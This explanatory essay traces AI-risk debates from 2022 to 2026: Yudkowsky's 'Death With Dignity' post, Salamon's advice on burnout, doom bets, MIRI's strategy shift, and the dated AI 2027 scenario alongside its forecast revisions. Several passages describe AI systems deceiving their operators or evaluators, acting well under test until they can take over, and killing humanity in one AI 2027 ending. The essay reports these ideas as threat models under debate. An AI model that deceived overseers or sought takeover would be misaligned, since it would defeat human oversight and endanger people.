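On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity obviously would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, so people should aim to help humanity die with "slightly more dignity". He thought no existing research would be ready in time. In his example, a researcher at DeepMind finds signs that a new system may be planning to deceive its operators. The signs are uncertain, nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't do this, and rival companies are close behind, so the managers continue the project.

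Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, and each doubling of the odds is worth one point. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is therefore worth about one point, the same as raising it from 50 per cent to 67 per cent. This lets a researcher who thinks survival is almost hopeless score as well as anyone else. The measure is good for morale but a bad way to choose between projects, since the second improvement adds about 167 times as much to the chance of survival. Yudkowsky recommended the idea mainly as a way to change one's emotional outlook.

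Yudkowsky also used it to argue against desperate measures. People who expect to die anyway may feel they have nothing to lose by backing a plan that works only if some unlikely assumption is true. He replied that they rarely stop at one assumption. A plan that needs three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, and it takes people and money away from more realistic work. He told readers not to lie, abandon their ethics or run through the streets wailing, partly because panic would make everyone who believed in the danger look foolish.

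At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, before calling the post a preview of what he might need to say later. He had just explained that he wanted to give people who might react badly an easy way to disbelieve him. In a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, a colleague at MIRI said that only the title and this answer were jokes and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. The colleague added that MIRI had not given up and did not require its staff to share his pessimism. About a year earlier, the colleague had surveyed MIRI's researchers, and the five who replied put the chance of disaster at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

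The joke was a mistake. It left MIRI's supporters asking for months whether its strategy had really changed, even though Yudkowsky had argued for speaking plainly in the same post.

The post drew more than 500 comments. One reader said it had finally convinced them to work on alignment, and another said it had brought them to tears. A popular reply objected that aiming for dignity was "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted for the sake of argument that the odds were terrible and that people should try to improve them, but found Yudkowsky's way of putting it depressing and likely to make people work less well. (In card games, an out is a card that could still rescue a losing hand.)

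*Success without dignity* disputed Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds. Its writer had heard no knockdown argument for doom and sketched how developers might reach powerful but safe systems without the careful preparation Yudkowsky thought essential, but admitted that others could easily name ways the sketch could fail. Disputing the odds was the more important objection, because if Yudkowsky's estimate was wrong, nobody needed a new outlook to cope with it.

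Yudkowsky gave no date. He claimed that humanity would fail whenever superintelligence came, so the world's survival to 2030 or even 2050 would not refute him. His post still added to a feeling that time was short.

### Salamon on living through an emergency

Anna Salamon had thought about AI risk since at least 2008 and had helped write an early statement of MIRI's aims. Salamon (2022) reported in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that various people had told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of AI. A moderator of the site where it was posted recommended the post, explaining that over the previous six months people had come to believe that powerful AI was coming soon and would probably go badly. The moderator added that many now felt they had to act at once.

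Salamon agreed that AI might well kill everyone, and offered two principles for deciding what to change in response. The first was that the right response depends on the time-scale. People can get more done for a while by skipping meals, sleep or exercise, running up credit card debt, or calling in favours from friends, which she called borrowing from the future. Skipping sleep may be right for someone who wants to achieve as much as possible in the next five hours, but not for someone who wants to do so over the next year. So if an emergency lasts for years, most of life should look close to normal.

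Salamon's second principle was that it matters how well people know what to do. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what would help, so it may make sense for her to work long hours at a mind-numbing job, even if it leaves her no energy for anything else. Nobody knew with similar confidence how to make AI safe. Salamon therefore thought people should protect their general abilities, such as their health, friendships, curiosity and knowledge of science, because these were more likely to be useful than whatever people would gain by sacrificing them.

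She said her conclusion depended more on the second principle than the first. She would not have been surprised if the greatest danger came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty. This makes her argument harder for people with short timelines to dismiss, since someone can believe that AGI is five years away without knowing how to make it safe. But her argument weakens as researchers find work that clearly helps.

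Salamon acknowledged that a frightening prospect can do people good. A friend of hers who had cancer came away with a clearer sense of what mattered, and fear of AI might similarly give someone the courage to drop pointless obligations. To judge whether the fear was helping, she suggested looking at whether the person was taking unusually good or bad care of their long-term abilities. The shock has probably been useful if they have started exercising and trying new kinds of research, but if they live on stimulants in a filthy house and have no time to read a textbook, they are wearing down abilities they will need later.

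### Burnout

Salamon thought she saw more burnout than was good for the cause. Some people were exhausting themselves in machine-learning internships they had taken because of AI risk, though she thought the work would do little to reduce it. Many told her they had lost the ability to enjoy serious hobbies or spend an idle day with friends. When a reader asked how many, she could name five people who had said this without prompting. She guessed there were about twenty more, but admitted she might have read too much into what they told her.

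Another commenter asked whether a group already prone to depression would have burned out whatever it worked on. Salamon had no comparison group, so her examples show that some people suffered but not how much fear of AI contributed. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, blamed poor working conditions, including heavy pressure and too little support from managers. Salamon partly agreed but said she had heard people use the emergency as a reason not to spend time improving those conditions.

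She also described how, in about 2016, she wanted to have a child but decided that she probably shouldn't, because timelines were short and she could contribute to AI safety. She consulted friends, and for several years the decision seemed to work. Looking back, she thought it had led to "a sort of bleached out depression" in which she found it hard to care about anything, including the work. She had also planned for a short push in 2009, when she told herself that she would need to work hard for only about five years, or perhaps ten, because by then other people would be doing nearly all the work. In 2022 she still thought she was a significant part of the effort.

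People were still citing *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* four years later, including in the June 2026 post "A simple argument for trying less hard".

### Objections to Salamon

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, liked the post but thought that writers on burnout tended to treat AI as separate from daily life. He argued that parents who save for their children's college also have a reason to reduce the chance that AI kills those children first. He also thought many people needed the opposite advice, because they asked too little of themselves and could do harder work without breaking down.

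A commenter replied by comparing prices. A top American college costs about $200,000 more than a state one over four years. Many parents would gladly pay that much to reduce the risk from AI by 10 per cent, but nobody sells such a reduction. One person's work usually changes the risk to their own child only slightly. Bensinger answered that he had a selfish interest in not being killed by AI. That is true, but it doesn't show that he could do much to reduce the risk, and his argument is much stronger for people who also care about everyone else's children.

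Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, doubted that burnout was always a mistake, though he said he was very unconfident. He argued that some people are good enough for a job in the field if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. He thought such a person might do the most good by trying the longer hours, even at the risk of burning out and leaving the field permanently. He found this especially plausible if current work was worth much more than later work because many more people would soon join.

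The strength of his argument depends on how fast the value of work falls. Suppose one person works 60 hours a week for a year and then quits, while another works 35 hours a week indefinitely. The first contributes more only if an hour's work loses more than about 58 per cent of its value every year. If the first person lasts two years, the threshold is about 35 per cent. Such steep losses are plausible if AGI is two years away or if hundreds of new researchers are about to arrive. Otherwise the person who works 35 hours contributes more, provided somebody will employ them.

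Salamon accepted that people should probably work 60 hours a week if everything depended on one engineering project with a year or two to run, but she did not think this was the situation in 2022. She expected AGI to take more than two years, which it did, and probably more than five. She also thought that experienced staff would be worth more than new ones, and that exhausted people were less likely to notice that their project no longer made sense.

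Another commenter, Shmi, asked whether people who dropped everything to work on AI safety knew how uncertain the timing was. Salamon replied that even if AI came in five years, most people would probably not help by giving up their hobbies and deeper interests. Shmi said that people would be right to sprint, dropping everything else, if they knew they had ten years' worth of work and only five years to do it. But nobody knew how long the work would take, or even whether it was possible, which Shmi compared to running a marathon of unknown length. Shmi wondered whether people were deliberately playing down this uncertainty to keep up the sense of urgency.

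### What a timeline changes

Working hours are one of the choices that depend on when AGI will arrive. Forecasters often state their timeline as a median, the date by which they think AGI has an even chance of having arrived. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the probability that AGI has not arrived after *t* years is 0.5^(*t*/*m*), where *m* is the number of years until the median date. The table applies this formula to four decisions.

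| Decision | Years until it pays off | Chance of paying off before AGI, median 5 years | Chance of paying off before AGI, median 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a degree | 2 | 76% | 93% |
| Train a newcomer to do research | 4 | 57% | 87% |
| Complete a long research project | 8 | 33% | 76% |
| Save for retirement | 30 | 2% | 35% |

A student with two years left will therefore probably graduate before AGI on either timeline. Dropping out makes sense only if those two years would be much more useful elsewhere, and it may close off jobs that require a degree. Retirement is very different, because someone whose median estimate for AGI is five years away may see almost no point in a pension. But if she doesn't save and is wrong, she will be old and poor, and if AGI goes well, she may still be glad to have savings. One commenter on Salamon's post argued more generally that drastic steps now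 could cause problems later if the danger is 20 to 40 years away.

A researcher's AGI timeline can change whether she should choose slow foundational work or quick work on current models. Suppose an eight-year project is worth 100 points if she finishes it before AGI, and nothing if she doesn't. She could instead do eight one-year projects worth 8 points each, and keep the value of every one she finishes in time. If her median estimate for AGI is five years away, the long project has an expected value of 33 points and the short ones together 36. If it is twenty years away, the long project is worth 76 points and the short ones 55.

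If she thinks the two medians are equally likely to be right, she should choose the long project, which then averages 54 points against 45 for the short ones. The short projects score slightly higher if AGI is near and much lower if it is far away. These figures are invented, and changing them can change the answer. If each short project is worth 12 points, the short ones score higher on both timelines, so the date doesn't affect her choice.

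In this example, a five-year median removes two-thirds of the slow project's value, which shows why some researchers wanted everyone to hurry. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* applied an even stricter test, asking whether a line of research had a plan that might solve the problem in under five years. It found very little that did, and counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team in a company of about 400. This shortage is a good reason to want more alignment researchers, but the five-year test treats a guess about timing as a deadline, and so ignores the one-in-three chance that an eight-year project would finish in time.

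A quick project may produce a method that works on current models but fails on a superintelligence. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that researchers liked projects they knew would succeed and lead to a published paper, and that this ruled out real research from the start. If he was right, each short project might be worth much less than 8 points, and even people with short timelines should prefer the long project.

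People face a similar choice between doing research themselves and field-building, which means recruiting and training others. Salamon recalled that in about 2008 she and some friends listed what they could hope for if they drew people into AI safety. By 2022 the money available matched her highest hopes, and more people cared than she had expected. She was disappointed only that so few of them had broad interests. The recruiting had time to work because AGI did not arrive in the meantime. Someone in 2008 who was sure that AGI would come within five years might reasonably have skipped recruiting, and the field would have been smaller.

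### Betting on the end of the world

Critics sometimes ask why people who expect doom don't bet on it. *Betting on AI risk* describes two common replies. Some believers say they acted on their views by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich. But this shows only that they expected AI to be valuable, since someone who thought it would cure every disease would have bought the same shares. Others say markets can't price an event nobody can foresee.

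Caplan (2017), an economist who found Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, bet him that unaligned AI would not end the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings if the world ended, so Caplan paid him $100 up front. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if he lost. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth.

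The bet is in effect a loan that Yudkowsky does not have to repay if everyone dies. Caplan pointed out that he could also double his money over the thirteen years by earning 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, so he saw the bet mainly as a wager that interest rates would stay below that level.

If Yudkowsky could earn 2 per cent a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030, and the terms would be fair to someone who put the chance of doom by then at about 35 per cent. The stakes therefore don't show that he expected the world to end by 2030. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky said he was trying to use this winning streak to save the world. The bet still has more than three years to run. If Caplan wins, he will have shown that unaligned AI did not end the world before 2030, but "Death with Dignity" never predicted that it would.

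Caplan wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had offered him the same bet until Greg Colbourn did. Colbourn also accepted a larger bet, of €10,000, on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and that the chance of doom if it arrived was about 90 per cent. His opponent, who wanted to raise money for animal welfare, put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million.

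If AGI was equally likely to arrive in each of those five years, Colbourn's figures imply a risk of about 18 per cent a year, nearly two million times his opponent's. Colbourn stated a probability as well as a date, so everyone's survival to 2028 would be clearer evidence against his forecast than survival to 2030 would be against Yudkowsky's.

### MIRI turns from research to the public

If alignment needs more years than remain, researchers can try to speed up the work or gain more time. MIRI first tried to speed up the work, starting a new research push in 2017. In December 2020, Nate Soares, one of its leaders, judged that the push had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update.

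MIRI (2024) announced that its top priority was now broad public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI "for a very long time". It kept some research going but expected to give it lower priority. MIRI wanted to speak candidly to bring its ideas into the Overton window, the range of views people take seriously. Yudkowsky had already taken his warning to a general audience in a short TED talk.

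Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that persuading the leading companies would not be enough, because if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. The new plan addressed this objection, since an agreement among governments could bind all the companies at once. But the agreement would have to include every country able to build such systems, and negotiating it could take years, so a very short timeline is a problem for this plan too.

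One reader of MIRI's (2024) strategy update called it rational and humble but asked whether staff hired for their technical ability could switch to policy and outreach. Having to change jobs after years of specializing is a practical reason to follow Salamon's advice about keeping general abilities. MIRI (2025) still explained the change by saying that trends in the field were "increasingly pointing to disaster".

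### Whether urgency makes people conform

A community that believes it has little time may also be less willing to question its plans. Salamon thought some people believed in an organisation's strategy partly because they wanted to work there, and that the organisation had reason to encourage this belief because believers work hard and stay loyal. A friend of hers returned from a gathering of effective altruists and joked that everyone asked which of 30 organisations you worked for, though all agreed that none had more than a 0.1 per cent chance of saving the world. Taken literally, those figures give the organisations a combined chance of at most about 3 per cent, and the friend complained that hardly anyone discussed the remaining 97 per cent.

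Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied this culture from outside. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its career advice and online forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed presented the work in progress at Princeton CITP, a research centre that also describes a companion project on how alignment researchers do their jobs.

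Ahmed and colleagues argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They gave the example of an imaginary student whose career and most of whose reading about AI risk are shaped by the same community. She joins a reading group on books such as *Superintelligence*, finds the community's forums, takes a job building language models because of what she reads there, and spends her evenings on safety papers that other members post.

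Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had started the project in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. Some computer science professors accepted grants that freed them from teaching for a term, without looking into the ideas behind the money. She had also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. The podcast *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarised her view that the community "is propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". It added that much of this urgency came from an American fear that China would build AGI first.

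The example of the imaginary student shows how such a spiral could work, but not how common it is. Urgency can also spread through a community because the danger is real. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community and chose not to examine others in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, AI ethics. Their paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors had collected papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, so the reviewers probably shared much of the authors' outlook.

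Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder criticism, that by building their own intellectual world these researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Short timelines make that trade more tempting, because a researcher who expects AGI in five years can post her work on a forum the day she finishes it, while a journal may take a year to publish it.

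Other evidence suggests that the community disagrees more than its critics think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them opposed such views than the interviewer had expected. Seventeen people are too few to show how common each view is across the field.

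*From Paperclips to Bombs* used a text classifier to track the community's discussions. It found that they shifted towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and shifted further, but by less, after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about the full range of risks, so the community had not split into camps. Members may have been responding sensibly to the same events, or following one another.

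In a comment on her post, Salamon shared a passage she had cut from it about why claims of emergency spread so easily. She argued that people pass such claims on because the claims include a call to do so, and that they are often in too much of a hurry to check them first. She stressed that this did not make any particular claim false. She recommended treating a demand for urgent action more like a request for money, and checking it slowly before agreeing. Pace wrote in a later review that the post had made him notice how attractive he found emergencies, because they left him with no difficult choices. It had also persuaded him that real emergencies are much rarer than he had thought, even when everyone around him is "screaming".

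## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: with and without a date

In 2025 two publications warning of extinction by a superintelligence with the wrong goals reached readers far outside the AI safety community. *AI 2027*, published in April, follows a fictional AI company almost month by month until its machines either kill everyone or narrowly fail to. Because the story is dated, people can compare it with real events, and they have already started. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September, predicts what will happen if such a machine is built, whenever that is, so a delay until 2060 would not make its claim any more or less true.

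### The scenario

The lead author of *AI 2027* (2025) was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and founded a small research group called the AI Futures Project. His co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote the story by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. Many times, they reached an ending, threw the draft away and began again.

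AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that in 2025 sells AI agents that can write code and order food but often make mistakes. It builds enormous data centres and trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 this model lets the company improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than its staff could alone. In mid-2026 China, about six months behind, begins to merge its AI companies into one national effort. During 2027 OpenBrain's systems take over all of its coding and then its research. As in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, each generation helps to build the next until one is superintelligent.

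The story splits into two endings when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is working against them. China is close behind, so stopping might mean losing the race. In one ending the company carries on, and a few years later its machines kill humanity with biological weapons. In the other it slows down and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, though a handful of people end up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his colleagues finished the first ending before writing the second, which they added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

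They chose a detailed story because very few people had tried to describe any plausible path to superintelligence, and they hoped that people who disagreed would write their own. Kokotajlo had also promised to continue a similar scenario he published in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like", which held up fairly well but stopped before the story was over. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but that working through a specific one can be valuable even if that particular story is unlikely.

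### The most likely year and the median

When the team began drafting in January 2024, Kokotajlo gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2027. By publication he had moved that date to 2028, but the story kept 2027, which he still considered the single most likely year.

A forecaster's mode and median can easily differ. Suppose she gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2025, 10 per cent in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 16 per cent in 2028, and spreads the remaining 49 per cent thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is 2028, and she thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

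In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replied that the articles had compared the team's old mode with its new medians, which made the change look larger than it was, and had implied that the team was once confident of 2027. The complaint is fair, but the team had helped to cause the mistake by putting the mode in the title of *AI 2027* and, as it admitted, by not reporting its old medians very prominently.

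The table gives each forecaster's median for AGI, which both now define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When he made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
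| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half announced in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If "2028" means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was a little over three years away when he published the story, nearly five years away in January 2026, and a little over three again that April, a year after publication. Lifland's median was then about a year further away than it had been at publication.

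Over a longer period, both men's dates have moved much earlier. Kokotajlo's 2018 forecasts imply a median of roughly 2070, but by the end of 2022 his date was 2027. Lifland's date in 2021 was 2060.

### Why the dates moved

Much of the delay in the forecast in 2025 came from changes to the team's own model. An outside critic had planned to wait for the predictions to fail, but examined the code when the story kept spreading. The team conceded that a graph it had posted did not show a typical run of the model, and it rebuilt the model that December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

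In April 2026 the team moved its forecasts earlier. It relied mainly on data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time this length takes to double from five and a half months to four. His median for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

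Part of this shift came from a change in the target. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, and succeed 80% of the time. After seeing how well Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 performed, he lowered the task length to one year. A threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling it brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the whole change. The new target may well be better, but he chose it by judgement. Lifland's dates for the automated coder are later than Kokotajlo's, and he attributed the biggest difference outside the model to AI Futures Project members' intuitions, calling it "a pure vibes-level difference".

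### Grading the first year

*AI 2027* included many numbers so that its predictions could be checked later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked them in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the story. They concluded that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the story's speed.

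The individual results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the story had scores rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story.
- A leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025. In the story this happened in June.
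- The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model in which AI automates coding in early 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph the team had originally published, which contained an error.

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on pace, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to stop these from dominating. A plain average gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. To their credit, they used the method that gave the lowest figure.

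They also used the result to correct the forecast. In the story, superintelligence arrives at about the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the speed, it would take 49 months and arrive in the middle of 2029. The team put it at mid-2030, after allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff. This correction is sensible as long as the world is following the story's path and only the speed is wrong. If AI improves at writing code but stays poor at the rest of research, moving the date back will not correct the forecast.

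Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 held up, though its authors acknowledged that some were easy. AI 2027 predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors now put the lead at two months or less. None of the predictions they could grade in 2025 tested whether a superintelligence would want to kill anyone, or be able to.

### The update of August 2026

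On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published a further revision, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved their dates slightly earlier. They also compared the AI 2027 scenario with events again and found that reality was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

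The score improved on 65 per cent partly because they dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. Their largest remaining error was about how much the public cares about AI, which one survey showed had not risen. They also conceded that, as far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects as it does in the story's chapter for mid-2026.

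The team's favourite new method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

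The starting uplift is uncertain. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though it believed these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in a survey. If the true figure is 1.2 and the other assumptions hold, the automated coder arrives about a year later, in the spring of 2029.

Kokotajlo extrapolated uplift, company revenue and METR's task lengths. He was struck that all three gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team admitted they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

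The team also changed what it was forecasting. Its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The team thinks this is more informative than guessing what governments will do. The assumption also makes the forecast harder to refute. If 2030 passes without AGI and some government has restricted research by then, the team can reasonably answer that its assumption did not hold.

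By early October the AI Futures Project had published no newer forecast. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

### The outcome without the date

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that people can predict what building a superintelligence would lead to, but not when someone will build one. MIRI had already published a similar case for free in *The Problem*, which Rob Bensinger wrote with major contributions from Mitchell Howe. It appeared on MIRI's website in February 2025 and on LessWrong a month before the book.

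Bensinger and Howe compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. A person playing Stockfish can predict that she will lose, even though she cannot predict its moves. Similarly, they believe that very few of the goals a superintelligence might have would leave room for people, even though nobody can say which goals it would have, much as most lottery tickets lose whichever number is drawn.

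Critics dispute an assumption behind each comparison. Stockfish has to try to beat its opponent because chess is a contest, but a superintelligence would be in a contest with people only if its goals conflicted with theirs. The lottery comparison works only if training gives a system its goals more or less at random. MIRI argues that it nearly does, because engineers shape a system's behaviour without being able to inspect or set its goals. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book for Lawfare, treats this as an open question, and readers can debate it now without waiting for a predicted date.

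MIRI does commit itself on timing, though loosely. Bensinger and Howe write that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within "the next year or two", and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away, which gives a window from about 2026 to 2045. If "moderately surprised" means a one-in-five chance, they were giving 80 per cent to arrival by 2045. If no such AI exists by 2046, it would be fair to say they misjudged the pace. They also put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively in the near term.

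The exact date matters little to MIRI's argument because of how long it thinks the remedy would take. It says that aligning a superintelligence could easily take several generations of researchers. If that means sixty years, work that began in 2025 would finish in 2085, far too late for a superintelligence built in either 2030 or 2060. MIRI would recommend a worldwide ban in both cases, with governments first tracking the necessary hardware so that they can shut development down. Kokotajlo's team is less pessimistic. One of its members agreed with a reader of the January post that the two groups differ over whether AIs doing research at a roughly human level could solve alignment in time, and thought there was a decent chance of building ones that were honest. On that view the exact timing matters much more, because most of the alignment work would have to happen in the months between the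 first such AI and the first superintelligence.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger and Howe also wrote that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human at it. A commenter objected that this had so far been false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and asked whether "very soon" could mean ten years. A defender of the essay conceded that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic". The concession matters because MIRI's case, like Bostrom's, is weaker if takeoff is slow.

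### What a date is worth

A dated warning attracts both attention and corrections. By the team's own account, almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. Because the forecast included numbers, a stranger could find errors in its model, and the team could see that they had been too optimistic about the pace. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave no such numbers. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave a different dated forecast, Anthropic's, only about a 6 per cent chance of coming true, but still gave the company some credit for making one. The writer wished that Anthropic had also made predictions for the years before, as *AI 2027* did.

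However, a single missed date proves less than either side tends to expect. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that Kokotajlo had moved his most likely year from 2027 to 2028 and now gave top-expert AI a 23 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A sceptic might give it 1 per cent. If it does not arrive by then, someone who had trusted the two equally should favour the sceptic at odds of only 9 to 7, because Kokotajlo had put 77 per cent on that result and the sceptic 99. If it does arrive, the odds are 23 to 1 for Kokotajlo. A fair judgement of his record would need many forecasts of the kind he graded in February.

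Unlike *AI 2027*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no date, so critics can rightly complain that no passing year will ever count against it. The claim could still be refuted. If somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods and people were still alive and in charge decades later, Yudkowsky and Soares would have been wrong. But nobody can run that test safely, so the evidence has to come from weaker systems, and it is less clear what evidence from those would count against the view of their institute, MIRI. It cites experiments in which models deceived their evaluators as signs of danger, but also holds that no amount of good behaviour in tests can show a superintelligence to be safe, since a dangerous one would behave well until it had a chance to take over.

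Both statements can be true, but good behaviour must then be some evidence of safety. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, that a dangerous system would pass a certain test 80 per cent of the time, and that a safe one would always pass. If the system passes, her estimate should fall, though only to about 88 per cent. Many such passes would lower it much further only if the tests were independent, which they would not be if the system was hiding its intentions. Still, anyone whose fear rises with each failed test but never falls with a passed one is not weighing the evidence.

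### When 2027 has passed

Some people in the AI safety community worried from the start about the year in the title of AI 2027. They feared that a missed date could embarrass everyone who had given similar warnings, including people who had never expected AGI so soon. One defender replied that no other title would have drawn as much attention, and that the story would do good even if AGI took longer, as long as readers understood the danger and the order of events. The team had considered calling it "What Superintelligence Looks Like", though the web address for that title also contained 2027.

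Sceptics are looking forward to the deadline. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) puts one sceptic's forecast on record, because he had pictured himself gloating at Christmas 2027 and realised that it would not count unless he had made a prediction of his own. It predicts that by then nothing particularly scary will have happened and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The forecast has a date but is hard to grade. If AI really doubles the speed of programmers at AI companies, as Kokotajlo estimated in August, the two men could agree on that fact and still disagree about whether it counts as meaningful self-improvement.

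Kokotajlo and his colleagues have responded to the worry mostly by being open about their forecasts, publishing revisions whether the dates move earlier or later. They point out that they were never confident of 2027, and they have added a paragraph to the story's foreword to make this clearer. They also wrote to the newspapers that had misreported them, but only one replied, and it denied making a mistake. In February they warned that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to say with much confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

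These answers should satisfy anyone who reads the forecasts, but they will not reach most of the people who remember only the title. The headlines of January 2026 show how the press is likely to report the story in 2028. The authors could have avoided much of this by not naming the scenario after its most likely year, though it would then have had a smaller audience. In July 2026 they published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about how the United States and China might agree to slow down. Its title also includes a year, but Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026), of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that it is a proposal, not a prediction.

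## September 2026: a resignation and the reply that nothing was new

### The post and the colleagues who backed it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and announced it in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model acquires its basic abilities. He joined Anthropic only in May 2026, according to *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026), a report in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* incorrectly placed all three years at Anthropic.

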